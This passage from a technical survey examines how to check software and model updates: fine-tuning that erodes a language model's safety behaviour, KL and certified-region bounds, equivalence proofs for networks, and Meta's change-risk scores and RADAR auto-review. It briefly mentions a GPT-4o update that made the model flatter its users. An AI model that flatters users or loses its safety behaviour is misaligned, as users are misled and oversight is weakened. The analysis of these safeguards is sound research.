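A model with two parameters shows how the third condition works. Let a be an ordinary parameter and b a safety-relevant one, both starting at zero. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − ab and the safety loss 50b², which has curvature 100. Training moves the parameters downhill on the fine-tuning loss, so a increases at a rate of 1 + b and b increases at a rate of a. At the first instant b does not move at all, and a filter that checked the initial gradient would approve the update. But as soon as a has moved, b starts to follow. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, and the safety loss is

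50 × (t²/2)² = 12.5 t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, from 0.00125 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2. If the gradient had pointed partly along b from the start, b would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only 4. Parameter distance roughly doubles in both cases. An early safety test is therefore poor evidence about a longer run, since a model that passes at t = 0.1 will have about 256 times as much loss by t = 0.4.

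The general theorem guarantees less than this example suggests. Springer and colleagues prove that the safety loss is at least a multiple of t⁴ minus an error that may be as large as a multiple of t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so the lower bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. The fourth-power law follows only if the error term is negligible, as it is in the two-parameter model, where the safety loss is exactly quadratic. Training also has to last long enough for the bend to outweigh any small overlap at the start. The paper's claim that the loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable" applies only to models that meet all three conditions.

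The experiments test part of the theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To check the first condition, the researchers estimated the curvature of the safety loss from 100 safe answers, one block of parameters at a time. A few directions dominated in every block. This supports the condition less strongly than it seems to, because if each answer contributes one gradient, a matrix built from 100 answers can't have more than 100 curved directions, even if the model has more.

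They then fine-tuned both models on seven data sets, and another model scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the scores for five of the starting points and data sets:

| Training data | Qwen, all parameters | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all parameters | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
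| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness scores did not rise after LoRA fine-tuning on the summaries or the mathematics problems. In Qwen, fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems increased harmfulness nearly as much as fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

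To predict the damage, they calculated an overlap score, which is the curvature term uᵀHu with the estimated safety curvature in place of H. It works like a parameter distance that gives more weight to sensitive directions. When they trained all the parameters, the score was much lower for most harmless data sets than for the harmful ones. It failed to identify one set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because the set damages safety, and under LoRA it had no clear link to harm. It also rated Qwen's mathematics problems as low-risk, although the resulting model scored 3.42.

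The researchers did not measure the third condition, which they considered too computationally demanding. They also did not track the safety loss over time to see whether it followed the fourth-power law, so that law remains a prediction. The evidence supports weighting an update by curvature, at least when all the parameters are trainable.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains the same losses by comparing the training data with the aligned and misaligned answers that the model would give. The theory predicts that earlier safety training has a lasting effect, so a model whose safe behaviour has faded recovers it faster the second time. If so, the effect of an update depends on the model's history as well as its present behaviour. The prediction needs careful testing, because Rao and colleagues found that an apparently quick recovery from emergent misalignment was largely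 due to the length of the training answers.

### What a limit on parameters can guarantee

A limit on the size of a weight change guarantees a limit on its effect if there is also a limit on how much each layer can amplify a signal. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) derives such a bound for ReLU networks. It measures each layer by its norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A small change to one layer's weights changes that layer's output slightly, and each later layer can multiply the difference by at most its own norm. The earlier layers limit the size of the signal that reaches the changed weights.

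Suppose every layer has a norm of 2, there are no constant terms, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. If an update changes each layer of a ten-layer network by 0.01 in the same norm, the output can change by at most 10 × 2⁹ × 0.01, or about 51. With 30 layers, the limit is about 161 million. Both limits are correct, but the second is useless because this simple bound assumes that every layer amplifies the difference as much as possible. Real networks seldom come near that worst case.

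### What a limit on output probabilities can guarantee

A team can avoid the parameters altogether and limit how far the model's output probabilities move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For one prompt, if the old model gives answer y with probability P(y) and the new one gives it with probability Q(y),

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability. Some reinforcement-learning methods already hold each training step within a KL limit, mainly to keep training stable.

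By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as "the answer contains a dangerous instruction", differs between the old and new models by at most √(KL / 2). A KL of 0.02 therefore limits the change in probability to √0.01 = 0.1. This bound applies even to kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, so it is a much broader guarantee than testing can provide.

This bound is weak for rare events. If the old model gave a dangerous answer once in a thousand times and the KL divergence is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality allows the new model to give one up to 10.1% of the time. A more exact calculation for an event this rare lowers the limit to about 2.4%, which is still a 24-fold increase that a safety team would rarely accept. Yet a KL divergence of 0.02 is already small. Over an answer of 200 tokens (pieces of text), it averages only 0.0001 per token.

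The guarantee also weakens with each update. If one update may move a probability by up to 0.1, ten may move it by up to 1, which is no limit at all because every probability lies between 0 and 1. Small changes can actually add up this way. An event that starts at 0.1% can reach about 77% in ten updates, each with a KL of 0.02 from the version before it. A team can prevent this by measuring every candidate against one fixed reference version instead of its predecessor. The limit of 0.1 then holds however many updates the team makes, but it restricts total improvement in the same way.

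Teams usually report KL as an average over many prompts, so the result also depends on which prompts they choose. An average of 0.02 is compatible with a KL of 2 on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest. For those prompts the limit is √1 = 1, which places no constraint on the new model's behavior. The average limits only how often harm occurs across that particular mix of prompts. Springer and colleagues point out that safety depends on the divergence on safety-relevant prompts, which may differ greatly from the fine-tuning prompts.

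### A certified region of parameters

In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues start from a property the model must keep, such as 90% accuracy on an existing task. They then look for a region around the current parameters in which every model has that property. If an update stays inside the region, nobody has to test the property again, whatever data or training method produced the update.

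The region is a box that gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit. To certify a box, the method calculates the range of outputs possible across it. For example, if a weight is between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 3, the result is between 5.7 and 6.3. Multiplying that result by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 gives a value between 5.13 and 6.93. Calculating these ranges through all the layers takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. For each test example, the method then gives the correct answer its lowest possible score and every wrong answer its highest. If the correct answer still beats the wrong ones on enough examples, every model in the box has the required accuracy on the test examples.

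A box that contains only the current parameters would pass this test, so the method enlarges the box step by step while penalising any loss of the property. Training can then proceed as usual, except that an extra step moves any parameter outside its limits back to the nearest permitted value. If the limits are 0.30 and 0.34 and an update would move a parameter to 0.37, it is set to 0.34 instead. To protect several tasks, the developers keep the parameters inside every task's box. The method therefore limits the size of the change to each parameter separately, with narrow limits where the property is sensitive.

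The certificate applies directly only to the examples used to calculate it. To extend it to new inputs, we need a random sample from the same distribution that the model will face, and the sample must play no part in training or in choosing the box. With 1,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, lowers the certified figure by about 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a certified 90% on the sample becomes about 86% for new inputs from that distribution. With 10,000 examples, the deduction is about 1.2 points. The guarantee no longer holds if users start sending different kinds of requests or an attacker chooses the requests.

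The certificate makes the network less flexible. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the network first learned one pair of digits and then had to learn another while its parameters stayed inside the box. It averaged only 20% accuracy on the second pair. The largest boxes weren't the most useful, because the search tended to widen the limits of parameters that hardly affected the output. Freezing 82.5% of the parameters raised the accuracy to 73%. A small sample of the second task was used to decide which ones to leave free. The guarantee on the first task still held, since it doesn't depend on how the box is chosen.

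The certified systems are small. The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified from end to end has two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer, probably well under 100,000 parameters. For ResNet18, a larger image network, they certified only the final classifier. In their experiments with commercial language models, they certified a single linear layer that detected hate speech or the sentiment of a message from the models' frozen numerical representations of text. The updated classifiers often performed about as well on the new data as an uncertified baseline, and kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the old data.

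Scaling up is difficult because the calculated ranges become too wide as a network gets deeper. Range arithmetic treats each quantity as independent, so if a value h lies between 5.7 and 6.3, it puts h − h between −0.6 and 0.6, although the true answer is zero. These errors accumulate over the layers and are worst for parameters near the input. In a deep network the box leaves the early layers almost frozen, so only the last few can learn. A company could use this method to certify a small classifier that filters a chatbot's answers, but the results don't extend to fine-tuning the chatbot itself.

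### Proving that two programs agree

Another approach is to compare the old and new versions directly and prove that they agree on every input. For programs, Godlin and Strichman named this regression verification in 2009. It relies on the fact that most of a new version is identical to the old one. Consider a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, before and after a rewrite:

```
old(n): if n <= 0 return 0, else return n + old(n - 1)
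new(n): if n < 1  return 0, else return new(n - 1) + n
```

The tool assumes that the inner calls, `old(n - 1)` and `new(n - 1)`, return the same unknown value t. It then has to show only that the two conditions agree for every whole number and that n + t equals t + n. An automated solver can do both at once. By induction, the two functions agree whenever both finish. The proof requires no description of what the function is for, and the tool can skip any function if the edit changed neither it nor its dependencies.

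The method has trouble when two functions change together. If a developer makes one function return metres instead of centimetres and adjusts its caller to match, the program behaves as before, but the tool can't prove that the function is equivalent to its old version, so it has to analyse the function and its caller as one unit. Loops whose structure has changed cause similar trouble.

Program proofs can still cover fairly large programs when the two versions correspond closely. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein proved that the machine code an ordinary compiler produced for the seL4 operating-system kernel was faithful to the 9,500 lines of C that earlier researchers had verified. The comparison was almost fully automatic, even though by line count the compiled kernel would be an entirely new program.

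### Proving that two networks agree

For networks, the usual property is ε-equivalence, which means that the outputs of the old and new versions differ by at most ε for every input in some region. Unlike the problem for programs, this one always has a computable answer for ReLU networks, because each unit is either on or off. But a network with three layers of 1,024 units has 2³⁰⁷² on-off patterns. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking whether two ReLU networks always choose the same answer is coNP-complete, as researchers had already shown for ε-equivalence, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

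The main advance came from analysing the two networks together. *ReluDiff* (2020) pairs each unit and connection of one network with its counterpart in the other and works through both in lock-step. Suppose a weight is 2.00 in the old network and 1.99 in the new one, and the input lies between −1 and 1. Separate analyses put the old result between −2 and 2 and the new one between −1.99 and 1.99, so the difference could be as large as 3.99. Joint analysis uses the fact that the input is the same in both, and finds that the difference is 0.01 times the input, never more than 0.01. At each later layer,

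new difference = w₁ × (difference so far) + (w₁ − w₂) × (second network's value)

where w₁ and w₂ are the old and new weights. The size of the update does useful work here. A small difference between the weights keeps the range narrow, so the tool is more likely to prove the versions equivalent. If the tool fails to find a proof, however, the versions may still agree, because it overestimates the difference at many ReLU units.

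Later tools reduced that overestimate. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) introduced tighter limits on the difference at each unit, and *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes DiffRNN, an extension to recurrent networks, which process sequences. VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, tracks the difference with shapes called zonotopes, which record how the errors in different units depend on each other. When a proof fails, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries to prove each half separately.

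VeryDiff was tested on networks that had been compressed by removing some of their units and, in some cases, trained further. On ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, it proved equivalence in 150 cases within two minutes each, against 121 for the best general-purpose verifier. On networks that read handwritten digits, the largest with three layers of 1,024 units, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases and the general-purpose tool in 175. The general-purpose tool found more actual disagreements between the digit networks, 110 against 62, because it also searches for them by running attacks.

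Most of the proofs for the digit networks cover tiny regions, such as all the slightly altered copies of one image. Two versions will normally disagree somewhere in a large region, so Teuber and colleagues proposed a weaker property: the new network must give the same answer wherever the old one was confident enough. VeryDiff proved this in 77 cases on networks that classify particle collisions, while the general-purpose verifier proved it in 18. How useful each proof is depends on the confidence threshold. For some networks, VeryDiff could prove agreement only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident, which excludes almost every input.

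*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement differently, by asking that the versions agree within ε on at least a stated share of the inputs near a given point. The method also handles networks with missing units by putting zeros in their place. It uses an inequality that accounts for how little the difference between the versions usually varies, which raises the proved share from 13.9% to 23.6% in the paper's one-dimensional example. Calculating the share directly from the same limits gives at least 78%, so the general inequality loses most of the guarantee even in a case simple enough to solve by hand. The share also counts all nearby inputs equally, regardless of how often they occur or how much depends on them. For example, a collision-avoidance network that differs on 1% of inputs may differ on exactly those that occur just before a collision.

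The benchmarks have hardly grown. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, whether one network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and evaluates a tool on 817 problems involving collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The networks in these problems are so much smaller than a language model with billions of parameters that reviewers of large models have to fall back on testing sampled inputs.

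Teuber and colleagues note that none of the available equivalence tools comes with a principled argument that its proofs still hold under rounding. The proofs treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the tool and the device that runs the network both round them.

### Properties that somebody has to write down

ε-equivalence and agreement on the chosen answer sound similar, but VeryDiff's tests included pairs of networks that satisfied one property and failed the other. Suppose the old network scores "turn left" at 0.52 and "turn right" at 0.48, and the new one scores them at 0.49 and 0.51. No score has moved by more than 0.03, so the networks are equivalent at ε = 0.05, the tolerance that the collision-avoidance tests used. The advice to the pilot has reversed. If the scores had moved from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.99 and 0.01, the advice would have stayed the same and ε-equivalence would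 have failed.

A certified region has the same limitation. The hate-speech classifiers keep their guaranteed accuracy on the original data set, but the certificate doesn't cover how they treat a dialect missing from that data set. If somebody had certified GPT-4o's accuracy on factual questions before the update that made it flatter its users, the certificate could have remained valid afterward.

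A rule that the new version must be equivalent to the old one needs no separate specification, because the old version serves as one, but it also preserves the old version's faults. A tool that compared the OpenSSH code before and after its one-character fix would correctly report that the two versions disagree when `id` equals `channels_alloc`, and the rule would block the fix. To approve it, a reviewer would have to specify instead that the program must reject that value and treat every other value as before. A tool could easily check this, but only after somebody had worked out which input the old code got wrong.

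## Risk scores learned from past changes, and how they perform in use

When reviewers can't write down which properties a change must preserve, they can still use a change-risk score, which measures how closely the change resembles past changes that went wrong. Most of the defect-prediction studies described earlier tested such scores only on old records, as Kurup and colleagues did at Prime Video. Meta uses its Diff Risk Score to decide which changes its developers may release without further checks, and its engineers have published results from several years of use.

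### How Meta built its score

To build a score, developers label past changes as harmful or harmless and describe each one by a set of features. They then fit a model that uses the features to estimate how likely a change is to be harmful. Changes that score above a chosen threshold have to wait or get extra scrutiny.

Meta's labels come from its incident investigations. Engineers investigate every serious incident, such as the loss of a core function or a billing fault, and record what triggered it, which is often a diff. This is much more reliable than SZZ, which attributes a fault to the last change to whatever lines a later repair altered. Organisations without such investigations can use reverts, as *ReDef* (2025) does, because a revert identifies the change it undoes. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of security flaw prediction, reports that the labelling method can substantially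 alter the training data and so a model's measured performance.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained several models on 855,282 diffs from one part of Meta, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused an incident. They tested the models on 181,052 later diffs, 305 of which had caused one. Because they split the data by date, no model could train on diffs later than those it was tested on, as could have happened in the Prime Video study.

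The model in use at the time was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability of an incident, the x's are the features, and training sets the weights b. Meta's engineers started with almost 100 candidate features and kept about a dozen, because many of the others measured much the same thing and because developers had to be able to understand why a score was high. They kept these:

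| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Edit | Lines added and deleted relative to the size of the file; whether the diff creates new files; whether it does nothing else |
| Diffusion | Number of files in the diff; number of people who have modified those files |
| Criticality | An earlier incident in the same file; an earlier incident in the same folder; whether the file is part of a highly critical service |
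| Files | Total logical complexity; programming languages |
| Author | Whether the author created the file; number of diffs the author has landed (merged into the shared code) |

Size affects the model directly through relative churn and the number of files, and indirectly through complexity, since long files tend to be complex. The model uses the logarithms of churn and the number of files, so going from 10 files to 100 adds as much to the sum as going from one to 10.

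Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, measured how much each feature improved the fit of a similar model. Knowing whether the diff touched a file with an earlier incident improved the fit by 488 on their scale, compared with 91 for knowing whether it touched a core service, 80 for churn, and 24 for the number of files. They describe churn as the number of lines changed, but their formula adds up the lengths of the modified files, so churn may measure how long the files were, and the 80 may overstate the importance of the edit's size.

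Before Meta had a risk model, it asked an expert in each area to list the folders where changes seemed most dangerous. Mockus and colleagues checked these lists against past diffs and found that they covered 27.3% of all diffs and 38% of those that caused incidents, which isn't much better than choosing at random. A model that scored only the files, mainly from their incident history, role and length, caught 56% of the incident-causing diffs while flagging the same share of all diffs. Adding features of the diff and its author raised this to 60.8%. When the share flagged was 20% or less, the file model did at least as well as the fuller model. So among the riskiest changes, the location of an edit was the main predictor of incidents, and its size added little.

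### What the score catches and what it misses

Meta developed the score for code freezes, periods such as holidays when companies stop releasing changes because an outage would be especially harmful or few engineers are available to fix it. With the score, Meta can hold back only the riskiest diffs. It holds back the top 5% at weekends, 10% in periods of intermediate concern and 50% when use is heaviest. A developer whose diff is held back can rework it, wait for the freeze to end or ask for an exception.

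Abreu and colleagues compared the regression with language models that read the diff's title, test plan and code. The best of them had 13 billion parameters and had already learned from Meta's code and past diffs. The researchers trained it further to answer 1 for diffs that had caused an incident and 0 for the rest, and used the probability it gave to the answer 1 as its score. It caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as the regression at the three thresholds:

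| Share of diffs held back | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language model | Incidents the language model missed | Diffs held back per incident caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 73.8% (225 of 305) | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 57.7% (176 of 305) | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 11.5% (35 of 305) | 335 |

At the weekend threshold, the better model still misses nearly three-quarters of the incidents. Even if Meta holds back half of all diffs, 35 harmful ones get through. The two models differ by 12 incidents at that level, which could be due to chance. False alarms are common because only about one diff in 600 causes an incident. When 5% of diffs are held back, developers delay 112 harmless ones for each harmful one they stop.

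The language model's main advantage is that it can read the diff. A diff that only adds comments can't cause an incident, but the regression may give it a high score because it touches a file with a bad history. But the language model still needed training on incident labels. Without that training, it caught only 12.1% of incidents at the 5% threshold, fewer than the regression. A model with 34 billion parameters that had not learned from past diffs caught 23.6% after the same training. The best model also worked in a second organisation within Meta, where it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents at the 10% threshold, while that organisation's own regression caught 26.3%.

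These models date from 2023, and Meta has continued to develop the score. Adams and colleagues say it can, for example, catch 60% of harmful diffs by flagging 10% of diffs, but they don't describe a test that produced the figure.

"Caught" means only that the model would have held the diff back. Holding a diff from Friday to Monday doesn't fix its fault. Mockus and colleagues write that weekend freezes are mainly meant to delay incidents until engineers are at work, which shortens the time to repair but doesn't necessarily prevent the incidents. During longer freezes, Meta also wants developers to make the diffs safer.

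The score is also not a probability. Because incidents were so rare, Abreu and colleagues trained the models on five harmless diffs for every harmful one, although the real ratio was about 431 to one. This inflates the estimated odds about 86-fold, so a diff that the model rates at 50% would have an actual risk of about 1.1%. The inflation doesn't change the order of the diffs, so it doesn't affect Meta, which works with percentiles. But a team that multiplied the score by the cost of an incident would overestimate the expected cost.

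### A randomised trial of an extra reviewer

The strongest design in this work is a randomized trial at Meta, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). Over five weeks, the researchers randomly assigned diffs that scored in the riskiest 5%, excluding configuration changes, to ordinary review (7,981 diffs) or a new procedure (7,813). In the new procedure, software chose an additional reviewer who knew the code and had worked with the author. Authors saw a warning if they tried to land the diff without approval from that reviewer or another expert. They could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, or avoid it by adding a safe way to switch the change off.

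The new procedure led to 6.18% more comments and 4.89% more revised versions per diff. Authors abandoned 13.09% more diffs, and 9.56% more diffs ended below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a diff to landing it rose by only 0.45%. These percentages are relative differences, not shares of all diffs.

Random assignment makes it likely that the new procedure caused these differences, but none of them is a difference in the number of incidents, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge. The final score is a particularly doubtful measure because a diff's author knows that getting it below the threshold avoids the extra review. Some may have removed a real danger, and others may have lowered the score without making the diff safer.

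The trial was also too small to measure incidents well. In the 2023 test, about one in 113 of the diffs in the riskiest 5% caused an incident. At that rate, the ordinary-review group would contain about 70 such diffs. If the extra reviewer prevented a tenth of them, the extra-review group would contain about 62, and a difference that size often arises by chance. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 20 times as many diffs, or about two years at the same pace.

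A second trial, on 5,372 diffs in the riskiest 2.5%, compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer. The newer method gave more weight to recent experience with the code and the author. The reviewers it chose left 9.94% more comments, but it made no detectable difference to the share of diffs that ended below the threshold.

### Whether risk information helps reviewers notice defects

Meta's trial tested a warning and an additional reviewer together, so it can't show what the information does by itself. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a tool called Gherald, which displays how experienced the change's author is and how often the affected files and functions have changed or contained bugs.

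The researchers had first tried JITLine, an existing model that predicts defects from a change's code and features, on two open-source projects. Only 49% of the changes it flagged in one project were defective, and 30% in the other. They judged that reviewers would not accept so many false alarms, so Gherald presents separate risk ratings for the author, files and functions instead of an overall prediction. They also left out change size, because reviewers can see it and the experiment used only changes of up to 200 lines.

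Each participant received three changes to a library of Java utilities, ranked them by risk and then searched them for defects. Agreement between the rankings and the actual defect density, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.77 with the Gherald tool and 0.53 without it. Participants with Gherald found 30% of the known defects on average, and those without it found 12%. The participants with Gherald also found defects faster, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

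The finding on defects is more informative than the rankings, since a participant could improve a ranking just by copying the tool's ratings, but it is fragile. The researchers had calculated that they needed 106 participants. Of the 90 who completed the experiment, they kept 48 after excluding people who, for example, had not understood the tasks or had taken unusually long. They tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.03. A test that also allowed for the tool making reviewers worse would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

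The evidence for Gherald comes mainly from the easier defects. Of the 16 participants whose sets included one of three harder number-handling changes, only four found any known defect (three of the nine with the tool and one of the seven without). The study also leaves open whether a low risk rating makes reviewers careless. This question matters for a change like the OpenSSH fix, where an experienced author might edit one character in a file with a good record.

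### Code freezes before and after the score

During the winter freeze of 2023, from mid-November to January, Meta's model flagged 16% of diffs for delay, and developers landed about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. Mockus and colleagues report that, compared with the previous winter's freeze, developers landed 42% more diffs and incidents fell by 52%. Incidents per landed diff therefore fell by about 66% (1 − 0.48 ÷ 1.42).

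Unlike the reviewer trial, this comparison measures incidents directly, but it compares one winter with another, and testing, staffing and the mix of projects may all have changed between them. The model's test results suggest that it can't explain the entire improvement. In testing, it had to flag 27.3% of diffs to catch 60.8% of the harmful ones. Even if it had caught as many while holding back only 16%, incidents per landed diff would have fallen by a little over half compared with having no freeze. The reported fall is larger, and it is measured against a winter that did have a freeze.

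In an earlier three-day trial in July 2023, the file model flagged 26% of diffs, and after exceptions about 17% had to wait. Mockus and colleagues report no major incidents despite record traffic, but three days is a short time to judge a model of rare events. Meta said in 2025 that developers had landed more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024 that a full freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it did not compare incident rates. The score's clearest benefit so far is that developers can keep landing changes during periods when Meta used to stop them.

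### RADAR and the safest diffs

Meta uses RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to approve some diffs automatically. Fixed rules first exclude certain code, including code that affects financial reporting. The diff must then score below a risk threshold. Next, a language model must rate, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, every part of the diff as belonging to a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of unused code. Automated checks come last. Edits that software generates by a fixed rule can skip the score and the language model if a person has approved the rule.

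Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Developers reverted RADAR diffs at one-third the rate of other diffs, and their incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. RADAR is designed to select the safest diffs, so its incident rate would be lower whoever reviewed them. The differences are far too large to be chance, but they don't show that automatic review is at least as safe as human review.

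The score alone could account for much of the gap. In the 2023 test of the best language model, before RADAR existed, the safer half of the diffs contained 35 harmful ones and the riskier half 270, so the safer half's incident rate was about one-eighth of the riskier half's. RADAR's other filters remove more of the risk. Adams and colleagues point out that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random. A fair test would send human reviewers a random half of the diffs that RADAR was ready to approve.

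The selection also makes RADAR weak evidence about the score. One organisation within Meta has set its threshold for automated diffs so loosely that the score has almost no effect, and it relies on the language model's reading instead. A low incident rate there may have nothing to do with the score.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they give only one pair of rates for all 535,290 diffs. The newly eligible diffs could have a higher incident rate than the earlier ones, and the combined rates would not show it.

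### Rare catastrophes and severity

A model trained on past incidents learns most about common kinds of incident. Meta's training data contained 1,981 harmful diffs, and a kind of failure that happens once in a decade would probably be missing. The strongest feature, an earlier incident in the same file, can be misleading for code that has never failed. The type of CrowdStrike rule that crashed Windows had worked for months, so a risk score based on its history would have been low.

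RADAR deals with part of this problem through fixed rules that apply regardless of the score. It also lists automated sources that may never land diffs without human review, because they have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas. Other sources must first go 60 days without an incident and land a minimum number of diffs. As with the installations before El Dorado, though, a clean record is limited evidence, because 1,000 diffs without an incident are consistent with an incident rate of 0.3%, nearly twice the average in the 2023 test.

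A score can also miss a whole category of change. Meta says code changes cause more of its incidents than any other category, but configuration changes also cause many. It is building separate models for configuration changes, which in 2025 were less developed than its models for code changes. The outages at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike show why such models are needed.

The score also treats all incidents alike. Suppose that delaying a diff costs a fixed amount and that the delay gives engineers a real chance to find the fault. If this always prevents the incident, holding the diff back is worthwhile when

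probability of an incident > cost of delay ÷ cost of an incident

If a delay costs $500 and an incident would cost $100,000, the threshold for holding back a diff is a 0.5% chance of an incident. If an incident would cost $10 million, the threshold is 0.005%, so a diff that is a hundredth as likely to cause an incident deserves the same scrutiny. Meta makes a rough adjustment of this kind when it holds back 50% of diffs in busy periods instead of 5%. Its regression also includes a feature for critical services, but that feature raises the score only to the extent that those services have more incidents.

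*Learning from Change* (2026) describes a more direct approach at a company in a regulated industry. Its software rates each planned change on the probability of failure, based on the deployment's complexity and past incidents, and on the potential damage, including how easily staff could recover. Approvers see the result before they decide, and at least two people must approve each change. The company keeps the exact rules and weights confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the combined rating ranks changes by expected harm.

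### Gaming the score

Developers who want to release a diff before the weekend have a reason to lower its score, and splitting the diff can get it past a score threshold just as it gets it past a size limit. If the threshold is 2%, a diff with a 4% chance of causing an incident passes once its author splits it into four pieces with a 1% chance each, though together the pieces still have a 3.9% chance of causing at least one incident. Splitting also lowers two of the regression's features for each diff, relative churn and the number of files.

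Meta's language model takes a diff's title and test plan as input, and the diff's author writes both. The author could therefore change the risk score by rewording them, without changing the program.

If developers move to smaller changes, prediction is likely to get harder, even if nobody is trying to game the score. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) describes experiments that removed the largest 10% to 40% of commits from the data. On average, more than 40% of the removed commits were defective. The remaining commits appear to be harder to classify, which suggests that part of the models' success comes from large changes that reviewers would notice anyway.

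In the Meta model that Mockus and colleagues studied, diffs with more reviewers and better-tested files had higher estimated risk, probably because engineers check code more carefully when they already distrust it. But a developer who saw such a score could lower it by testing less. Because many features carry much the same information, Meta could replace these features with others that predicted about as well and that developers could sensibly act on.

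As further safeguards, Meta lets developers land a flagged diff if they give a reason, and it logs the reasons. The exception reduces the temptation to disguise a risky diff. Paraspatki and colleagues warn that the logged reasons may be incomplete or "strategic". Meta could test for gaming more directly by following up diffs that developers reworked until they fell below the threshold. If these caused more incidents than diffs that had the same score from the start, the rework would have lowered the scores more than the actual risk.

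### Code written by AI

The 2023 models learned from diffs that developers wrote before AI agents produced much of Meta's code. Some features may mean something different for an agent. For example, the regression uses the number of diffs an author has landed as a sign of experience, but an agent can land thousands in a week without learning anything about the system.

So far, evidence from open-source projects does not suggest that AI-written changes are more dangerous on average. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to merged pull requests and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to have introduced them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human ones. But people may give agents easier tasks, so neither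 result shows that an agent would do better on the same change.

Size may relate to risk differently in AI-written code. In one sample, 34% of commits by another agent, OpenHands, added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human commits in the same projects. If longer AI commits are no more dangerous than shorter human ones, a score trained on human changes will flag too many AI commits. The sample contained only 41 AI commits and 58 human ones, or about 14 large commits in each group, so the difference in size may be due to chance.

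The growing number of diffs is a more certain problem. If reviewers can examine 5% of diffs and the number of diffs grows by 51%, as diffs per developer did at Meta in a year, the same reviewers can examine only 3.3%. They will miss more of the harmful ones even if the score is as accurate as before. Keeping the score accurate also takes work. *KG-Commit* (2026) points out that labels arrive only after a delay and the proportion of defective changes drifts over time, so a model always learns from somewhat outdated examples. Abreu and colleagues expect to retrain their models periodically for the same reason.

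RADAR's rules for AI-written diffs depend on the source's record as well as the score. By default, a diff from an AI source must be among the safest 20%, and Meta relaxes this to 50% for sources with a good record. Human-written diffs must be among the safest 5% by default. A looser limit for AI diffs can make sense because many AI sources repeat one narrow task, which gives Meta a track record for that task. Approved AI diffs land only after a delay, during which a person can reject them.

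Meta also limits how many diffs each AI source may land in a day, from 10 for some to 2,000 for the most trusted. This protects against a fault that the score can't detect, but 2,000 a day is a high limit. If engineers took a week to trace an incident to one of the most trusted sources, that source could have landed as many as 14,000 diffs by then.

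## Comparing behaviour before and after a change

A change-risk score predicts problems from the record of earlier changes. Reviewers can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and measure how their responses differ. Engineers call this differential testing when the versions are programs. The result doesn't depend on the size of the edit. Tests would find no difference after renaming the `price` variable, but could find one after the one-character OpenSSH fix.

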